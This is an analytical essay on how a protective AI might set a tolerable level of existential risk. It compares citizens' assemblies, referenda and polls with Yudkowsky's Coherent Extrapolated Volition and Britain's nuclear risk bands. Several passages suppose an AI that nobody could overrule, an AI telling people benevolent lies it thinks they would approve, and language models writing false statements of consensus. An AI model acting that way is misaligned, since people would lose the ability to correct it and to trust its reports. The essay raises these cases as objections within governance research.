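Some evidence supports the third reason. Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. But survivors of a famine can vote out the government that allowed it, which gives governments a reason to prevent famine that doesn't apply to extinction.

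A defender of the existing field could add that concern about extinction doesn't require techno-utopian values. Shulman and Thornley, for instance, base their case for much more prevention only on what citizens would pay for it. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views condemn extinction, but they deny that many of those views would give the distant future so much weight or agree on which futures are worth protecting.

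That leaves the first reason, which is hard to answer because the choice turns on values, not on knowledge of viruses.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision affects outsiders, they can't easily opt out, and the stakes justify the effort of consulting them. A risk of extinction meets all three conditions. The paper's examples include choosing the safety thresholds an AI system must meet before release.

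### Who votes, and how

A referendum gives everyone an equal say, but it usually offers only two options, so whoever writes the question has a lot of power. One voter among billions also has little reason to study hazard rates.

Legislators can study the subject and amend proposals, but people elect them on many issues at once. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, of whom 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues, so a politician could ignore the danger and lose very few votes.

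A citizens' assembly tries to combine equal standing with careful study. Organizers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population, and the members question experts, debate and vote. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, and in 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people from around the world discussed climate change. Cremer and Kemp recommend sending proposals for reducing existential risk through such assemblies and then to a wider public for approval.

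A hundred people is a small sample, though. If 55 percent of the world wants a strict limit, there is about a 13 percent chance that its supporters will be a minority in a random assembly of 100. With 1,000 members, the chance is below 0.1 percent.

Choosing an assembly's members by lottery also matters, because an assembly of volunteers might start with a very unusual view of the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who chose to attend a Harvard event about AI and extinction. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was about 50 percent. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent.

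Governments could instead negotiate a limit. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The principle that humans must keep control sets no limit on risk and doesn't specify which humans should have control. But it would rule out a protective AI that nobody could overrule, even if a worldwide vote had chosen its tolerance level.

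Separate national votes can't produce separate limits, because everyone shares the same risk. If each person in the world has one vote, India and China together have more than a third of the total. If each country has one vote, countries with less than a tenth of the world's people can form a majority. The choice of voting rule could change the result, since Jones's model implies that poorer people should accept more risk for the sake of growth.

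The size of the required majority matters as well. Suppose voters differ as follows, and each prefers whichever limit is closer to their own.

| Highest yearly risk the voter would accept | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25% |
| 1 in a million | 30% |

Under simple majority rule, one in 100,000 beats every other limit. The outcome can differ if any change needs two-thirds of the vote and voters change the limit tenfold at a time. If the limit starts at one in 1,000, 80 percent will tighten it to one in 10,000, but only 55 percent want to go further, so it stays there. If it starts at one in a million, 70 percent will loosen it to one in 100,000, where it stays. The same voters end up with limits that differ by a factor of ten, so whoever sets the starting point still has great influence.

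A rule could make it harder to loosen the risk limit than to tighten it, because extinction is irreversible. But tightening the limit can also be irreversible if it brings in the neck tags and they make opposition impossible.

### Votes for children and future people

About three in ten people alive are under 18. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents cast votes on their children's behalf. This would give families more weight, but parents might use the extra votes for what they want themselves.

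Future people are harder to represent. If 10<sup>17</sup> of them had one vote each, everyone alive today would together hold about one vote in 12 million, and whoever voted on behalf of future people would decide the outcome. Giving future people a fixed share of seats in an assembly would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the share and the delegates, and future people could never dismiss a delegate who served them badly.

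Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who can advise and criticize public bodies but can't overrule them. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, researchers asked some residents to discuss the town's plans as if they lived in 2060. Those groups gave more priority to difficult problems that would take a long time to solve, while groups speaking for the present concentrated on existing needs. The method might make an assembly more patient, though the participants were still guessing what people in 2060 would want.

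### How much risk the public says it would accept

Most polls about AI don't ask what chance of catastrophe is tolerable. The best exception is a 2025 Australian survey of 933 people, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). The table paraphrases three questions, and its last column adds a rough interpretation.

| Question | Result | Limit it suggests |
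|---|---|---|
| Should AI be at least as safe as commercial flying? | 94% say yes | About 1 in 53 million a year |
| Would you accept a 1% risk of catastrophe to solve climate change and extend lives by 20 years? | Half would not | Around 1% in total, for those benefits |
| Would you delay advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would | Less than 5%, if waiting makes AI safer |

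The first limit assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Commercial flying kills about 150 people a year, and a one in 53 million chance of killing eight billion people gives the same expected number of deaths.

These limits differ greatly, even allowing for the fact that only one is yearly. The question about flying mentions no benefit that people would have to give up, so they can demand the highest standard without weighing it against anything. The second question includes a benefit in return for accepting risk, and a referendum on it would be close to a tie. Officials could get a stricter or looser limit by choosing which of the two questions to ask.

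The second result also comes closest to testing Häggström's prediction that most people would refuse such a risk even for a much longer life. On Bostrom's simplest arithmetic, 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to one-third, yet half of the Australians refused a risk of 1 percent. Someone with 40 years left and nearly the most cautious attitude Buchak allows would still value the gamble at about 58 years, so her kind of caution can't explain the refusals. The people who refused may have cared about what happens to everyone else or doubted the benefits.

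American polls are less specific about risk, but they fairly consistently show support for caution. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

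Support for caution falls when it requires a sacrifice. According to Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, 43 percent of Americans in a September 2026 poll by Public First said they would accept falling behind other countries in AI if that was necessary to make AI safer, while 37 percent would take the risk in order to lead.

Opinions also change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45 to 44 percent. If concern keeps dividing along party lines, a risk limit tied to elections could swing back and forth with them.

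*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults. Their most popular choices for who should decide were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, followed by technology companies. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 American voters and 120 AI experts. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, and the voters wanted slower progress than the experts did.

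So a public that can choose who sets the limit might well choose experts. That would still be a democratic decision if voters could take the power back. But all of these answers came from people in two rich countries with about 5 percent of the world's population, so they are weak evidence of what people elsewhere would say.

### Dread

People judge danger by more than the number of deaths they expect. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study in which Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Laypeople's rankings depended more on what Slovic called dread, which is strongest for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. New and poorly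 understood hazards also worried people more.

A man-made virus that could end civilization has nearly all of these features, so voters would probably demand a much stricter limit for the laboratory than for a road that causes the same number of expected deaths.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks much of this is error. He argues that when people feel strongly about an outcome, they think about how bad it would be and neglect how unlikely it is. He would give experts more influence, so that policy follows people's values but not their mistakes. In 2006 Dan Kahan, Slovic and others replied that fears often express a view about how society should be organized, so an expert who dismisses a fear as a mistake may be overriding a value.

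Both can be right about different parts of dread. People can reasonably object more strongly to a risk that somebody else imposes or that mostly benefits others. But a voter who wants the same precautions whether the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 or one in a billion is ignoring a difference that matters. An assembly could test for this by giving its members the probability in several forms, such as per year and per century, and checking whether their answers agree. If members still want a strict limit once they understand the odds, the AI has good reason to treat their dread as a value.

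Intuition can also make people too relaxed about extinction. When Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare a disaster that kills 80 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone, most did not see extinction as uniquely bad. Many more did when prompted to think about the long-term future. An assembly's organizers could therefore influence the limit just by deciding whether to put the long-term future on the agenda.

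### Consulting people and letting them decide

In 2019 and 2020, a French citizens' convention of 150 people deliberated for months and drew up proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter," but the members did not have the final say. Macron immediately rejected three proposals, and the government weakened many others.

Ovadya and colleagues provide a scale for telling such cases apart by how much power an authority has given up. The right-hand column applies the scale to the protective AI.

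| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example for the tolerance level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Designers choose the limit |
| 1 | Informs the decision | An assembly recommends a limit, and designers do what they like with it |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The assembly's limit takes effect unless designers veto it under rules fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The AI must follow the assembly's limit |
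| 4 | Starts automatically | A new binding vote follows whenever the estimated risk doubles |
| 5 | Controls the process itself | Public bodies also decide when and how to hold votes |

Surveys reach level 1 at most. A 2023 project arguably reached no higher. In it, the AI company Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for an AI. The company edited the results and used them to train a research model, and later used one of the principles in a model it released. Meta's Oversight Board, which isn't representative of the public, operates at two levels. Its rulings on individual posts are binding (level 4), but its advice on broader policy is only level 1.

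A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, a binding process only commits everyone to a bad decision, so they rate a process's quality separately from its power. They also ask whether the authority can bind itself, which is a serious problem here. A company that breaks its promise to an assembly can end up in court, but no court could force a protective AI with overwhelming power to accept a new limit, so its designers would have to build in that obedience before switching it on.

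In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The statement gives the public something like a veto, but it doesn't explain how to measure buy-in. Either a favorable poll or a binding worldwide referendum could qualify.

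The institute also published Bryson Gillette's survey, which suggests that strong buy-in is far away. In it, 64 percent of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, with 30 percent ruling it out entirely and 34 percent ruling it out until someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. That 34 percent might change their minds if the scientists' condition were met, so the two conditions aren't independent. A year later, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

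### When the majority is wrong

Voters are bad at comparing tiny probabilities, so a referendum between limits of one in a million and one in ten million would mostly measure which one sounded safer. Voters could instead decide how many lives a cure must save to justify a given number of expected deaths, or how many years they would wait for a safer laboratory, and the AI could work out the limit that fits their answers. Because the AI would control the calculation, people would need independent experts to check it.

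A majority might also risk a minority's lives. Suppose 60 percent of voters are old or sick enough to gain from releasing a risky treatment, and the other 40 percent are young and healthy. The majority can expose the young to a danger they have no reason to accept. Requiring a larger majority would protect the young, but it would also let them block a treatment that the sick need. It might be better to rule out some options before the vote, such as any risk whose benefits go almost entirely to one group. Judges or a constitution would then set part of the limit, and voters would set the rest.

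The most serious objection is that voters could not reverse a decision that led to extinction or permanent tyranny. Democracies make many mistakes and survive them because voters can change their minds. Losers also accept defeat partly because they may win next time, which would be impossible after either outcome.

This counts against any method of setting the limit, including leaving it to experts. But voting has a special weakness, because a rejected project can be put to the vote again until it passes, and then the decision is final. Suppose the public votes every year on whether to allow one dangerous and irreversible project, and each vote has a 10 percent chance of passing because of a temporary mood. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one vote passes is 88 percent.

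If the project needed two yes votes in a row, the chance would fall to about 16 percent, assuming that each year's mood is independent of the last. Patients would then wait at least an extra year for the cure, even if the public had made up its mind.

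## Asking what people would want if they knew more

A passing mood or a misunderstanding can decide a vote. A protective AI might avoid both by working out what people would want if they understood the question and had thought about it long enough. The best-known plan of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). He proposed it as the starting goal of a superintelligent machine, but a protective AI could also use it to decide how much existential risk to tolerate.

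### Wanting the other box

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him the empty box because he asked for it wouldn't help him.

This case is easy because a Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the real one. Now suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone wants to know how he would program one. He would need years of education before he could answer, and he might end up with any of several answers. Yudkowsky uses three terms for these difficulties, and the examples in the table apply them to a tolerance level.

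| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | After more thought, a woman might settle on one in 1,000 or on one in a million |
| Muddle | How far a person's wishes contradict each other | A man would be angry if the AI closed the virus laboratory and angry if it didn't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now | A woman would need ten years of study to see why she would accept more risk |

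At a short distance, the person would readily agree with their extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they would be unable to understand it.

### When the AI may act

Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together." The third condition excludes wishes that people would disown. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, his extrapolated volition doesn't include the murder. The fourth condition requires the AI to predict how people would influence each other, since nobody develops their values alone.

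The AI acts only where it can predict these wishes and they agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one shared by 60 percent. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

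The procedure is only a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes might replace with a constitution, a legislature or nothing at all. Yudkowsky expected it to provide "emergency first aid" and otherwise leave people to run their own lives. He also treated the plan as unfinished, and within days of writing the essay he doubted whether the starting version should include the rules about how much agreement each action needs.

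Bostrom discusses the plan in chapter 13 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as the main example of what he calls indirect normativity. Designers who use this approach specify a method for finding a goal instead of the goal itself, and leave much of the thinking to the machine. His reason is that people are probably wrong about a great deal. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be mistaken. Earlier moral views also allowed cruelty, such as burning cats for entertainment in sixteenth-century Paris. Building today's moral views permanently into an AI might preserve errors just as bad.

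He thinks even bitter opponents might accept the method, because a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist would each expect better-informed people to share their view. The AI also doesn't have to merge every way of life into one. People with different favorite dishes can still agree that food shouldn't be poisonous, so the AI could prevent poisoning and let them cook what they like.

### Extrapolating a tolerance level

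To apply the method to the virus laboratory, the AI would first correct for people's factual errors. An easy case, like the diamond example, would be a woman who wants the laboratory closed because she thinks the virus can pass through its air filters. If it can't, and she would change her mind on learning this, the AI should count her as willing to let the work continue.

Errors about probability are harder to correct. Suppose a man would approve each of a thousand laboratories that has a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, but would never accept their combined risk of 9.5 percent. He has to change one of these views, and arithmetic alone doesn't determine which. He might decide that each laboratory is too dangerous, or that 9.5 percent is bearable. If the AI can't predict which he would choose, correcting his error still leaves it with a range of risk levels he might accept.

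Next, the AI would predict what people would think after discussing the matter together. Healthy young people would hear from patients who need the cure, and patients would hear from the parents of small children. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on research suggesting that people seldom have existing preferences about new situations. They form them as they reflect, and prompting them to consider trade-offs makes their answers more stable. If this is true of existential risk, the AI would be predicting a level of risk that people would settle on through discussion, rather than finding one they already have in mind, and a different discussion might lead them to a different level.

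Finally, the AI would look for agreement. In this invented example, humanity consists of a bold group and a cautious group. The table gives the highest risk each group would accept over a century, before the process and after each step. Correcting mistakes brings the groups closer, but reflecting together changes nothing.

| Stage | Bold group | Cautious group | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
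| Before any correction | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1,000,000 times |
| Factual errors corrected | 3% | 1 in a million | 30,000 times |
| Errors about probability corrected | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times |
| After reflecting together | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times |

Correcting people's mistakes has resolved most of the original disagreement. But even with no mistakes left for the AI to correct, one group still accepts a 1 percent existential risk and the other accepts only 0.001 percent.

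### Why the gap might never close

The gap can be that large without either group being confused. Suppose both groups agree that the technologies the AI might allow this century would make humanity's future 1 percent better, and agree on the chance that those technologies cause extinction. The bold group goes by expected value, so it accepts a risk of up to about 1 percent. The cautious group gives a probability *x* of extinction a larger weight, *x*<sup>0.4</sup>, so it treats a chance of one in 100,000 as the bold group treats a 1 percent chance.

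Buchak holds that people can rationally differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes, so both attitudes may be reasonable. The cautious group gives the worse half of outcomes about three times as much weight as the better half, and she puts the limit of reasonable caution near five to one. If attitudes to risk are basic in this way, knowing more and thinking faster would make each group surer of what it was choosing but wouldn't make the two groups choose alike.

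A believer in expected utility theory could reply that the cautious group is making a mistake, which it would correct with enough thought. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that rational agents don't have to follow the theory, partly because the arguments for it assume that people must be able to rank every pair of options. They also point out that the theory covers how to pursue preferences, not which preferences to have. Even if everyone followed it, the gap would reappear if one group thought extinction a thousand times as bad as the other did.

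Yudkowsky hopes for agreement partly because many disagreements rest on mistakes, or on impulses that people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since two hostile peoples want opposite things, whereas the goodwill of Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. There is less reason to expect agreement about risk, because few people regard caution or boldness as a vice. Still, a timid person might wish to be braver, or a reckless one more prudent. If many people felt this way, extrapolating them toward the people they wished to be would bring their attitudes to risk closer together. Researchers could begin to find out by asking people whether they would change their attitude to risk if they could.

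Yudkowsky doesn't promise agreement either. He accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, and says that designers mustn't force an answer if so. Häggström (2014), reviewing Bostrom's book, suspected that even one person's values might be impossible to reconcile. He reasoned that people want something to strive for, so a good life has to lack something. But getting what they strive for would make life better, and repeated improvements might end in a life with nothing left to want, which most people would find meaningless. He wasn't sure how serious the problem was. Someone who wants both complete safety and a life with real dangers would face a smaller version of the same problem.

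### What the AI does with a range

Both groups would stop any risk above 1 percent and allow any risk below one in 100,000. Between those levels, the outcome depends on whether the AI needs agreement before it intervenes or before it lets a risk go ahead.

| Total risk over the century | Bold group | Cautious group | AI that needs agreement to intervene | AI that needs agreement to allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
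| 1 in a million | Allow | Allow | Allows | Allows |
| 1 in 1,000 | Allow | Stop | Allows | Stops |
| 1 in 50 | Stop | Stop | Stops | Stops |

Whoever programs the AI's default chooses the tolerance level. If the AI needs agreement to intervene, the level is the 1 percent the bold group wanted, but if it needs agreement to allow a risk, the level is the one in 100,000 the cautious group wanted. Yudkowsky's advice to be slow to act on a "yes" and quick to heed a "no" doesn't settle which default to use, because the cautious group is saying no to the risk and the bold group is saying no to the AI's interference.

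The AI could choose a level between the two, but the result depends on how it averages them. The ordinary average is about one in 200, while the midpoint in powers of ten is about one in 3,000. Neither is a level that anyone's extrapolated volition would select.

A range is still useful. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, so even the looser limit of 1 percent would require the AI to cut the risk by a factor of about 17. Both groups would want at least that reduction, which resembles the agreement about poisonous food in Bostrom's example. It would be a mistake for the AI to shut down just because it couldn't find a single number, since humanity would then face risks that both groups wanted it to stop.

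Bostrom also considers an AI that does what is morally right, whether or not people would agree on it, and uses its superior intelligence to work out what that is. This could set a tolerance level only if there is one morally right attitude to risk. If the right act were always the one that produced the most pleasure, the AI might turn the accessible universe into machinery for pleasant experiences. Human beings wouldn't be the most efficient machinery for this, so an AI meant to prevent extinction could cause it in order to do what is right.

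### The level in the meantime

Some tolerance level has to apply before the extrapolation is finished, because the laboratory is either open or closed today. Yudkowsky expects programmers to spend years refining the procedure before it takes over revising itself, though a superintelligent machine might make the predictions quickly.

Suppose the process takes ten years. With an interim level of one in 1,000 per year, humanity could run a total risk of 1 percent over the decade, which is the bold group's allowance for the entire century and a thousand times the cautious group's. An interim level of one in a million per year could still use up the cautious group's whole allowance before anyone knew what that allowance was. A stricter level would protect it, but if the laboratory's cure would save 10,000 people a year, 100,000 people would die because the laboratory stayed closed for the decade.

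A defender can reply that the AI doesn't have to wait, because it can act on its best guess and improve the guess as it learns. Bostrom points out that some guesses are already easy. People would surely prefer a future of rich and happy lives to one spent sitting on stools in a dark room in pain. But easy guesses like this don't help the AI choose between tolerating a risk of one in 1,000 and one in a million. If it thinks humanity might want either, it has to decide how cautiously to treat its own uncertainty, which already requires an attitude to risk.

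Bostrom finds the same circularity in choosing a decision theory for an AI. Designers might tell the AI to use whatever theory people would endorse after long thought, but the AI would need another theory while it searched for that one, and could make an irreversible mistake by using it. He suggests a deliberately simple and dependable rule for that period, designed to replace itself later, and says nobody yet knows whether this can work. For a protective AI, the simple rule would include a number for how much existential risk to tolerate, which the designers would have to choose.

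### Whose wishes, and which version of them

The AI also needs to know whose wishes to extrapolate. Bostrom lists doubtful cases such as fetuses, people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds. One option is to start with all living adults and let their extrapolated wishes decide whom to add. Anyone left out then depends on the generosity of those included. If the AI acts only on broad agreement, a selfish minority could block protection for them.

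Yudkowsky thinks a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become a normal adult, so an AI that extrapolated only that mind might produce something that wasn't recognizably human. It is hard to see what level of existential risk such a being would accept, or why its preference should matter.

Yudkowsky concedes that if 80 percent of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, it could vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He won't add a bill of rights to prevent this, because programmers who fixed the result in advance would in effect be taking over the world.

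Even for a single person, the answer depends on how the AI idealizes her. Yudkowsky describes the ideal calculation partly as watching what someone's opinion would be after growing up for fifty years. A 25-year-old's extrapolated self would then be 75. Bostrom calculates that old people should accept more risk from superintelligence than young people in exchange for a cure for aging, because they have less to lose. The AI would somehow have to add fifty years to her experience while keeping the interests she has at 25.

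*Constructive Alignment* (2026) has this problem in a more modest setting. It proposes judging an AI's effect on someone by whether they would endorse the whole course of events in retrospect, and acknowledges that the answer depends on when they look back.

People sometimes change their minds without correcting a mistake. A cautious woman who takes up mountaineering may become bolder without learning any fact she had missed. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution. Informed preferences help when people change what they want through learning or reasoning, but not when preferences drift or when people deliberately remake themselves. People also adapt to their circumstances. A generation that grew up with Bostrom's neck tags might sincerely want to keep them, and an AI that extrapolated from that generation's preferences could report that humanity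 had always wanted to be very safe.

### Checking the answer

An outsider could check the AI's arithmetic and its claims about air filters, but nobody could check its claim that humanity, after centuries of imaginary discussion, would accept a risk of one in 3,000. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of their flaws, raises this objection to extrapolated volition in general. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which people need for almost any goal and can test today. An AI that followed extrapolated wishes might tell people a benevolent lie if it concluded that they would approve on reflection, but the proposed standard would forbid this. The standard would make an AI's risk estimates more trustworthy, though it wouldn't determine how much risk to accept.

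A false report of agreement would be especially hard to detect. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models may write polished statements of agreement where people still disagree, or retreat into safe abstractions that avoid saying whose interests must give way. Both the bold group and the cautious one could accept the statement that "humanity seeks a prudent balance between safety and progress," but it would leave the AI free to choose any level of risk.

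People could test the AI's predictions over short periods. The AI might predict what a citizens' assembly would decide after a month of study, and the organizers could then hold the assembly and compare the results. A run of accurate predictions would be real evidence that the AI understands how people change their minds over a month, but weaker evidence that it understands how they would change their minds over fifty years.

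The AI may also predict the views of populations better than those of individuals. Yudkowsky imagines it being 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on some point, even if it couldn't predict what any one of them would think. He worries that very detailed predictions might require simulating people so closely that the simulations became people themselves, and that avoiding this could bias the results.

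### Living under wishes that nobody has

Suppose the AI sets the tolerable risk at one in 3,000 and almost everyone alive objects. It could reply that they would agree if they were wiser. Like other appeals to hypothetical consent, this reply doesn't show that anyone has agreed.

Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should leave it there, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering "for their own good." He thinks a superintelligent machine needs different precautions, since it could predict better and might not share the human urge to interfere. But this helps only if people can check that the machine does predict better and lacks that urge.

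*Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects that extrapolated volition belongs to a tradition that treats conflict as the result of mistakes, and that it gives an ideal nobody can know precedence over people's actual views. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise denies that humanity has a hidden common goal for AI to discover, and argues that people have the particular moralities of their own cultures. On this account, a culture that prizes daring and one that prizes prudence may share no underlying view of risk for the AI to find.

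Part of this criticism does not apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* separates the theory that extrapolated wishes define what is right from the plan to build an AI that follows them. Someone can support the plan and reject the theory. Yudkowsky says the output would have no moral authority, and that people who disagreed with it would have no duty to change their minds. But the AI would still enforce the risk level, so they would have to live with it.

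His main defense is that the alternatives are worse. Someone has to decide what the AI does, and programmers have no special right to put their own views into it. He asks them to imagine advising terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. The programmers wouldn't want the terrorists to write their moral code into the AI, so they shouldn't write in their own. A designer who accepts more risk than most can apply the same test. She wouldn't want a more cautious rival to impose his tolerance level on her, and would probably prefer that he consult everyone's considered wishes.

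### A last veto

Yudkowsky's other safeguard is a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI takes over and answers only yes or no. The programmers may switch the machine off but not steer it. He would give them about three attempts at a satisfactory procedure, because with many more they would be choosing the result themselves. Even three attempts give them some influence. If each version of the procedure independently has an even chance of returning a tolerance level they like, they have a seven in eight chance of seeing at least one.

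He also has doubts about letting people today veto the future. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including its interracial marriages. A judge with today's prejudices might likewise reject a result because she couldn't appreciate why it was better.

Bostrom leans toward a preview of the verdict, though he worries that people who had agreed in advance to accept it, each confident of winning, might fight over it once they saw it. Designers could first build a separate AI that only answers questions, and ask it what the real one would do. He would let a reviewer veto the result, but only a few times before the whole project ended.

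Previewing a tolerance level should be easier than previewing the entire future. The AI could publish the number, the projects it would close, and the deaths it expected from closing them and from letting them continue. The level could then go to a worldwide vote instead of a single judge for approval. People would live under a level they had accepted, and the extrapolation would serve as a well-researched proposal. But the vote could bring back the misunderstandings that the extrapolation was meant to remove. Voters would probably accept a level close to their current views and reject one that took ten years of study to appreciate. Each rejection would also leave the interim level in force, which would suit anyone who preferred it.

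### Negotiating instead of extrapolating

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up the search for humanity's preferences, idealized or not. They think nobody knows how to turn an abstract standard like extrapolated volition into instructions for a machine. They also doubt that any developer with a realistic chance of building a single AI to serve everyone would have an incentive to make it impartial, and fear it would serve its creators' values instead. They would prefer many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the affected people have negotiated. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and plans for a messy collection of people and organizations with different goals.

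This works well for a travel assistant, because two people who want different things from one can each have their own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when an AI system does serious harm to outsiders, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. A limit on existential risk is such a standard, and it has to be the same for everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that systems may sometimes have to follow norms people *would* agree to, because negotiating every detail would take too long. That still requires some guessing about what people would want.

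But people can agree on a limit without wanting the same one. The bold group might accept one in 3,000 if the cautious group agreed to pay for safer laboratories, and both could still think the limit was wrong.

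## Combining several methods in one rule

The bold group and the cautious group could combine several methods to settle the limit. For instance, voters could set the highest risk allowed, and experts could work out how far below it each laboratory should stay. British nuclear regulation and Dutch flood protection have both set safety limits in roughly this way.

### Britain's three bands

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the agency that licensed reactors, to publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable, because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk." Many experts believed that the numbers were too difficult for ordinary people, or that people didn't want to know them. HSE published the guidelines as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear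 power stations* in 1988, invited comments and revised the document in 1992.

HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People accept a risk if they are content to leave it as it is. They tolerate it if they put up with it for some benefit and expect someone to keep reducing it. This distinction gives three bands of risk.

| Yearly risk of death to one person | What the operator must do |
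|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk at any cost, or stop |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Keep up the existing precautions |

HSE based these numbers on risks people already faced. One in 1,000 was about the most that large groups of workers, such as miners at the coalface, ordinarily accepted. HSE made the public limit ten times stricter, which happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. One in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home. After an inquiry into another station, at Hinkley Point, HSE added a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear plants.

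In the middle band, operators may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. HSE describes this as a multiplier on the value of that safety. The multiplier rises with the risk, so an operator near the top of the band might have to spend several times what a measure is worth. The courts had never put a number on the multiplier, and neither HSE nor the industry wanted them to.

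HSE ends its document by saying that Parliament and the public, not the regulators, must weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks.

The 1992 version also left a gap that would matter for existential risk. The 1988 version had suggested a limit of one major accident in 10,000 years for a whole program of modern reactors. In 1992 HSE fell back on a limit for each plant, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and the government would approve stations one at a time. A protective AI that did the same could approve a thousand laboratories without checking their total risk against any limit.

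British officials are now arguing about who controls the middle band. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) concludes that the government, not individual regulators, must define how much risk is tolerable. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) keeps the three bands but says that the nuclear industry and its regulators have come to interpret them too cautiously. One example is a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's exposure to radiation from nuclear sites, although the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

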